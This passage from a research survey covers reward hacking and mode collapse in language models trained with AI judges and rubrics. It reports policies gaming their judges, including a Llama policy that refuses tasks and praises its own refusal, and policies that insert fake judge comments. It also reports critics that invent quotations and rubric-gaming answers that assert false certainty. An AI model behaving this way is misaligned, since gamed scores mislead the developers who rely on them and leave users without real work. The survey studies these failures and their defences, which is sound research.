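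The policy took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the bonus, and it started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones early in training, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. This is probably because rewarding good answers also reinforces anything that tends to appear in them. A trial run of 200 steps would not have revealed the problem with self-praise.

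Once a model began exploiting a planted bias, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. The planted biases also damaged the models' general writing. The model scored 4.4 on WritingBench after instruction-following training without a planted bias, and 3.9 to 4.0 after training with one.

### Scoring the policy with a better judge

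In real training nobody can observe true quality directly, and paying people to score every version of a policy would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the usual substitute for human scoring, a stronger "gold" judge. Their gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold judge.

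The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d · (a − b · d)

In the best-of-n formula, d(a − bd), d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting value of zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(a − b ln(d)). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

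Random error alone would not produce the fall. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of a higher proxy score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of quality, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 2 points better. Quality therefore still improves, but by less than the score does. For quality to decline, there must be another problem, such as a bias toward features that conflict with quality, or text so unlike the proxy's training data that its scores are no longer a good measure of quality.

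Policies exploited the reward model less when it was larger or trained on more labels. A reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More comparisons let developers train a policy harder, but when comparisons are the limit, increasing them from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise performance by only about 12%.

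### When the policy deceives the gold judge too

A gold judge can reveal reward hacking only if it does not share the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the test can fail badly when the two judges share weaknesses. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote reasoning modelled on the gold judge's. The researchers then used GRPO to train three small policies on the judges' scores.

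Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold scores fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall in gold scores and raised their peak, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the fall.

The gold scores of policies trained on reasoning judges climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently declined the task and then praised its own refusal. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the gold judge still rewarded it.

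The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. In the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy had learned to refuse requests, yet it scored 89.6%, ahead of two much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Kimi K2's 85% came from the same test. The Llama result is not evidence that K2 cheated, but a high score on this test cannot show that a model writes well unless someone also reads the answers.

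The table below compares several judges by their agreement with the gold judge on fixed examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.80 | Severe reward hacking |
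| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.86 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 0.89 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.86 | Rises, then falls |

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed examples did not predict what happened in training. Policies trained against the judge with rubrics still ended up reward hacking, even though that judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. The rubrics, which were specific to each request, raised the agreement of a judge with no special training from 0.42 to 0.61, but they did not make the trained judge harder to exploit.

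A judge needed both long reasoning and examples of the gold judge's reasoning to produce policies with high gold scores. This may be because imitating that reasoning also gave the small judge the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to deceive one could deceive the other. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that some of these weaknesses are common among language models. But the effect was not universal, since policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard.

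In another experiment, training with pairwise judging also produced a policy that gave deceptive answers. A reasoning judge compared all the answers in each group with one another, which made training take about six times as long as with pointwise scores. The policy's deceptive answers scored 90.8% on the creative-writing test.

Stronger judges resist some simpler tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write long, repetitive and excessively polite replies. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the model found other tricks. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used in training because of its cost.

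### Undeserved credit and missing criteria

A rubric can fail as a reward if the judge applies it badly or if it leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these problems separately on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

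Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted the credit as undeserved if all three checking models rejected it. On medical questions, the undeserved share of new credits rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on medical questions.

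The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which was not used for training. The medical policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues trained their medical policies against the same weak judge, so those policies may also have earned some undeserved credit.

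Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. It also gave credit for claims that were only implied and for answers that were only roughly on topic. Story rubrics could have the same problem. For example, the criterion "The keeper makes a choice that has a consequence" has two parts, and a judge might give full credit for a choice that changes nothing.

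A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves out what matters. The three checking models compared answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with answers from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

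The rubrics' emphasis on what an answer should include may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was for verifying that claims were true or penalising unwanted content. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group, but lowered it slightly in the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

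Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong, and a policy can satisfy most inclusion criteria by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they did not train on rebalanced rubrics. Their rubric-free judges were language models rather than doctors. But such judges usually favour longer text, so ordinary length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter original answers.

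No comparable measurement exists for fiction, but the same pressure could arise there. In the lighthouse rubric, 75% of the weight rewards things the story includes. The rubric has no penalty for tedium, so a policy could earn all of that 75% with a tedious story full of brass fittings, with a fateful choice and a last line that repeats the first.

Rubrics for advice can also reward false certainty. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues asked 11 models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that said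 the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

Across 150 such questions, a strong model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one for 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates are uncertain because they depend on the model that checks for dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 questions, the measured rate for the same rubrics and answers was 33%, 76% and 67% with three versions of the checker. The attacker was a prompted model rather than a policy in training, so the study shows that the flaws exist but not how often a policy would find them during training.

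### Dropping criteria at random

Training a policy against a fixed rubric can repeatedly reinforce the same shortcut. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The method requires no extra judging.

Without dropout, training on medical rubrics followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, was the gold judge. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

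Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research. It mainly slowed the decline in scores, and barely changed the peak scores on HealthBench-Hard. On ResearchQA, the largest policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria dropped and 16.4 points with half of them dropped. On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

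The method works by adding randomness. On average, this only rescales each answer's relative advantage, but it makes the advantage vary more when it depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second only 0.16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than one-criterion tricks, although Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established explanation.

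Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and the method drops each independently half the time, it drops all three at once only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time, and this gave better gold scores in both subjects.

### Revising the reward during training

Moonshot's rubrics banned self-praise in advance, but developers can also add criteria as the policy's answers change. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version. When the model found an important difference that the rubric did not cover, it wrote a new criterion. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests that included general requests and science questions.

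*RARE* (2026) replaces rubric criteria that no longer distinguish between answers and keeps the rest. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in rubrics before training begins, and a developer could still update those rubrics later.

Evidence from writing tasks suggests that new criteria help only partly. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play with several kinds of reward. They checked the outputs for predefined signs of reward hacking and used three language models to judge quality.

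| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Writing outputs with signs of hacking | Role-play quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 |
| Criteria added from the policy's answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 |
| Criteria drawn from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 |
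| Whole reward system revised | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 |

Training against fixed rubrics nearly doubled the rate of reward hacking on writing tasks. Changing the criteria during training made the increase smaller, but only EvoRS, which revises the whole reward system, brought the rate below where it started. Every five training steps, a model examines recent answers and their scores. It can change the criteria, how the judge scores them or how the scores are combined. For example, an answer with invented statistics can still score well if accuracy is one criterion among many, so the model might turn accuracy into a separate penalty. It tests each proposed change on the same recent answers and keeps the existing reward if no change is better.

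Adapting the reward during training improved writing quality by only half a point over the best fixed rubric, but it improved role-play much more. Model judges supplied all the quality scores. A new run started with the final version of the reward system scored just 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play, so the benefit came from adapting the reward as the policy changed rather than from finding one better reward.

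Baldo and colleagues applied a similar idea to the reward model behind the "galactic" stories. Every five steps, a large model read 32 recent stories with their rewards and looked for repeated patterns that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could add a penalty for one new pattern each time, and a smaller judge subtracted 0.5 from a story's reward for each penalised pattern it found. With these penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with a peak of 58.9 and a final score of 54.8 without them.

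This method keeps what the reward model has learned about readers' preferences. But it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers, and it requires a judge to check every answer.

Retraining the reward model against the habits it had wrongly rewarded was less successful. Baldo and colleagues tried this in a counselling task, where the policy had learned to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%), and training the policy against it again ended in reward hacking, mostly through different habits.

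### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, a second player points out flaws that the judge might miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A generator wrote a solution, and a critic argued that it was wrong. The same Gemini model learned both roles, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was correct. The critic's reward was 1 minus the generator's, so it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

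| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checked answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with checked answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak through much more training with the critic than with the judge alone, where it fell after peaking and the policy learned to include comments that appeared to come from the judge. The hacking started sooner when the judge saw two competing solutions than when it judged one at a time.

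The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 50–150 words. The critic still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic sometimes made up quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply helped in that case, but made no difference with the standard judge.

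Debate may not work as well for stories or poems as for mathematics, where an error is either there or not, because a critic can find something to object to in any piece of creative writing. In the greetings study, a judge that saw only a greeting's flaws rejected nearly everything. A debate about fiction would therefore probably need someone to defend the text as well as attack it, and the judge could still be swayed by persuasive arguments instead of judging the text well. Kenton and colleagues leave the use of debate on subjective tasks to future work.

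### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks and then falls, a developer can stop training near the peak, but the training reward can't be used to find it. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after quality, as judged by the stronger models, had stopped improving. A KL penalty doesn't locate the peak either. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting model.

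Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write answers. They then measure how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. If their tokens have a typical probability of 40% with the rubric and 30% without it, the gap is ln(0.30/0.40), or about −0.29. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

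In all four training runs, the gap correlated with the rubric scores from the three checking models at between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. Under the weak judge, it then levelled off or widened again, which a developer could have used as a signal to stop training.

Wang and colleagues tested another kind of warning system, a model that reads the training logs and looks for the point where hacking begins. Researchers can test such a detector with planted biases because they know which habit it should find and roughly when the habit appeared.

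The gap cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, because it measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, but the rubric-free judges still preferred the original model's answers.

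## Loss of variety when one judge stands in for many readers

A policy can become repetitive even if it never exploits its judge's mistakes. Each ghost story it writes may be good, but a hundred users who ask for one get much the same story. Researchers call this mode collapse because the answers cluster around the most common kind, or mode. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poems.

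This concentration is the goal when a task has one right answer, as in arithmetic, because the model should give that answer every time. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, though, and a policy that settles on one stops producing the others. A judge that scores one story at a time cannot detect this loss, because a copy of a good story is just as good when read alone.

### How a narrow majority takes over

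The exact solution of the penalised objective shows how this happens:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here π* is the ideal policy and Z is the rescaling factor, which cancels out of the odds of one answer against another:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose a model writes wistful and comic stories equally often, and readers prefer the wistful one in 55% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this split implies a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy favors wistful stories by e^2.0, or about 7.4 to 1, so it writes them 88% of the time.

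If a single judge supplies the labels and picks the wistful story in 95% of pairs, the reward gap is ln(95/5), or about 2.94. At β = 0.1, the odds then favor the wistful story by about 6 trillion to one.

| β | Wistful stories, labels from readers | Wistful stories, labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | All but one in 6 trillion |

At β = 1, the policy produces the two styles in proportion to their votes, and any smaller β makes the majority style more common than its share of the votes. Training usually stops short of the ideal policy, so these figures indicate only the direction in which training pushes the policy.

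The judge in this example could score very well on a test of agreement with the majority of readers, but its labels don't show that the readers were almost evenly split. Soft labels would preserve the split only if the judge's probabilities matched it. Even capping those probabilities at 60%, as Bai and colleagues did, would give 98% wistful stories at β = 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the starting model could write above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in a formal sense, because a style that appears once in 6 trillion stories has a probability above zero but no reader would notice it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that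 when the penalty is weak, the policy that maximises the objective tends to be concentrated, so optimising more accurately would not help. If the judge rewards two styles equally, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a style that was rare before training stays rare.

None of this depends on who supplied the labels. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) observes that maximising reward without a KL penalty collapses a language model's range of outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

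### Human labels also favour familiar writing

Human labels can narrow writing even when readers have no preference between two styles as such. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α · ln π₀(y | x)

so that, when α is positive, an answer earns extra reward for being likely under the starting model. Putting this reward into the exact solution raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2. Two equally good kinds of joke that the starting model wrote 80% and 20% of the time, a ratio of 4 to 1, would end up at 16 to 1, or 94% and 6%.

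To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People still tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they cannot go directly into the exponent above, which applies to whole answers. As a rough example, suppose two equally correct answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability, about the change that Nik Khah and Bahreini measured in Zephyr's stories after fine-tuning. With α = 0.57, the reward gap is 0.285, and people would choose the more typical answer 57% of the time. At β = 0.1, that slight preference multiplies the more typical answer's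 odds by 17.

But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect a sensible preference. Readers may also value surprise more in fiction than in the general assistant answers that make up HelpSteer.

### Where in training variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version of the model was trained to reason before answering, and the Instruct version was trained to answer directly. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

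| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference training, accounts for most of the total loss of variety in both versions. Think was fine-tuned on answers from only two models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrower range of sources caused Think's larger loss. After fine-tuning, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove.

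On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate this from a loss of variety in correct answers, the researchers measured variety among correct answers alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on instructions with strict format requirements. This method doesn't work for stories, because they can't be sorted into correct and incorrect.

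Stories started with the most variety and lost much of it. The 16 stories for a prompt had as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones before post-training and about 2.6 afterwards. Yet GPT-4.1-mini picked the post-trained models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike, so counting distinct words would not have revealed the loss of variety.

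In the same study, models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's, probably because their rewards did not cover creative writing. This result is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning with a story judge would preserve variety.

Other studies locate the loss at different training stages. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that each successive stage narrowed story continuations on every feature measured. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The training data may explain the disagreement. *Character-Name Concentration* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training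 data. Although a judge might reward such a pattern, the pattern did not originate with the judge.

People have wrongly blamed preference training without checking before. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early and influential post on the subject, helped spread the mistaken belief that RLHF explained the behaviour of one OpenAI model, and its author later apologised.

### Similar answers from different models

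A user who wants more varied stories may not gain much by switching to another company's model. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

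In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a group at Stanford objected that answers to unrelated prompts are a weak baseline, because any two metaphors about time will share a topic, a language and a rough length. Among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

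Schaeffer and colleagues' own data still contain a lot of repetition. The river appeared in 80% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and in 90% of the metaphors in the original researchers' data. It is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might repeat it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small survey, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

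Jiang and colleagues also tested automated judges on these prompts. They collected ratings from 25 people for each answer, far more than the usual one to three, and compared the average with scores from reward models and prompted judges. The correlation was weaker when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some decline is inevitable, because any imperfect judge correlates less well with people when the answers differ little. But these are the cases where a judge's scores most reduce variety. If people like two answers equally and the judge scores one higher, training will favour that answer even though people don't prefer it.

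### What AI feedback adds

Much of the loss of variety would happen even without AI feedback, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples makes outputs more alike, human labellers favour familiar text, and reward maximisation exaggerates any majority preference in the labels.

Training against a single reward model can still remove much of the variety that remains after ordinary post-training. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and one reward model to further train an already post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. The average number of distinct answers to a prompt fell from 5.3 to 2.1, and for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 3.0 to 2.3. Karouzos and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because their final stage rewarded checkable tasks.

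An AI judge probably makes the problem worse in two ways. Its labels can be far more one-sided than those of a group of readers, as in the wistful and comic example. It may also prefer predictable text more strongly than people do, as the models that Wataoka and colleagues tested did. If many developers use the same few judges, their policies may also grow more alike. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and AI-written training text as possible reasons why models are similar, but did not test any cause.

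How much AI labels add to the loss of variety is uncertain, because none of these experiments isolates their effect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy on the same pairs of stories, one with labels from many readers and one with labels from a single AI judge, then count the distinct stories each copy writes.

### Rewarding difference

One remedy is to make variety part of the reward. DARLING, a version by Li and colleagues, uses a small classifier to identify which answers to a prompt mean essentially the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

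Suppose the policy writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its multiplier is 2/3, while the other jokes have a multiplier of 1. If the bug jokes score 0.9 for quality and the others 0.7, the final rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so the policy now learns to favour the less common jokes. A nonsensical joke would gain little from being different, because its quality score would be low.

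| Model and training | Distinct answers | Creative-writing rating (EQ-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.3 | 636 |
| Llama 8B, quality reward only | 2.1 | 659 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.5 | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before | 3.0 | 737 |
| Llama 70B, quality reward only | 2.3 | 1,261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.3 | 1,531 |

DARLING restored the variety and also produced the highest ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that a more varied policy explores more and so finds better answers. However, the creative-writing ratings came from a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the published examples also suggests a side effect. When a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version named three different shops in four answers but added a long justification each time.

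Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO instead. They trained on stories from Reddit's writing forum and multiplied each pair's loss by how much the winning story differed from the others for its prompt, so unusual winners counted more. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more variety with a 5% drop in quality scores. For a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model's stories included a bear prince and an underwater haunting.

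The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because two stories differ from each other by the same amount. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but using better stories or adjusting the loss fixed this. Large datasets may not be necessary, since *Diverse, not Short* increased variety with 3,000 preference pairs, selected so that the gain did not come from shorter answers.

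These methods preserve only the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' openings and emotional arcs became more uniform even under training designed to preserve diversity. A policy could vary its characters and settings but still begin every story with the weather and end it in quiet acceptance.

Another approach, proposed in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, changes the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the wistful and comic styles earned rewards of 55 and 45, the policy would write them 55% and 45% of the time instead of 88% and 12%. For stories, though, someone must first decide which ones count as the same outcome.

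### Using judges with different tastes

When a panel of judges stands in for a varied readership, the variety of the output depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. In a hypothetical panel of 100, 55 judges pick the wistful story in 95% of pairs and 45 pick the comic story equally often. If the developer pools their votes as labels, wistful stories win 54.5% of comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy writes them 86% of the time. If the developer instead trains a reward model for each judge and averages the scores, the policy writes them 95% of the time. Both methods are far better than relying on one of these judges, but both still overrepresent the majority's preference.

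Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and others, who found that a single reward can amplify a majority preference until it almost completely dominates. Chakraborty and others propose MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whichever group the policy serves worst. In the example, the policy would then write each style half the time. It would do the same if only 5% of readers liked comic stories, which may be more comic stories than a developer wants.

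The judges must also differ in taste. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of models may add little variety if its members were trained similarly. Keeping only the labels on which several models agree makes labels more reliable but discards the pairs on which tastes differ. *Rewarding Creativity* uses this filter for part of its data.

### Asking for a spread of answers

A user or developer can also recover some variety without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompt that asks for five answers with their probabilities. This might work partly because a model that gives nearly the same answer each time can still describe a wider range of answers, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests.

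Zhang and colleagues compared this prompt with two simpler ones across several leading models of 2025. The scores below measure how much the answers differ in meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

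For jokes, asking for a list of five produced most of the gain. Human ratings showed the same pattern, rising on a four-point scale from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, a plain list barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, but a list with probabilities raised it to 3.06. Asking only for low-probability answers increased variety further.

Rewording a request for a single answer has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

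Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone. But their test was to suppress the model's written reasoning, which did not restore variety overall, and they did not try asking for several answers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their prompts, which do ask for several answers, recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. A product could run such a prompt without showing it to users and give each user one of the five stories at random. If it used a judge to choose the best one instead, the judge's preferences would narrow the selection again.

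## Where human judgement still enters, and how few human labels can suffice

Even when no person labels a training pair, human judgement usually shapes the AI judge's own training, the criteria in its prompt and the final test of the policy.

### The human input inside AI feedback

| Stage | What people contribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training the judge | Preference labels and graded answers | Bai and colleagues started from a model trained with RLHF; Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter their grading examples |
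| Writing the criteria | Principles, rubrics and the wording of the prompt | The 16 principles of Constitutional AI; the rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction |
| Tuning and checking the judge | Texts that people have already scored or chosen | Clicks and copies in the greetings study; the 200 human-scored texts that led Tourajmehr and colleagues to choose Claude over GPT-4o |
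| Testing the policy | Ratings of the finished writing | The 22 evaluators in the greetings study |

Human judgement also enters through the judge's own training. Companies tuned general-purpose judges such as GPT-4o partly with RLHF, so a developer who prompts one to compare two stories benefits from human labels that someone else paid for. Any bias in those labels can pass through the judge to the new policy.

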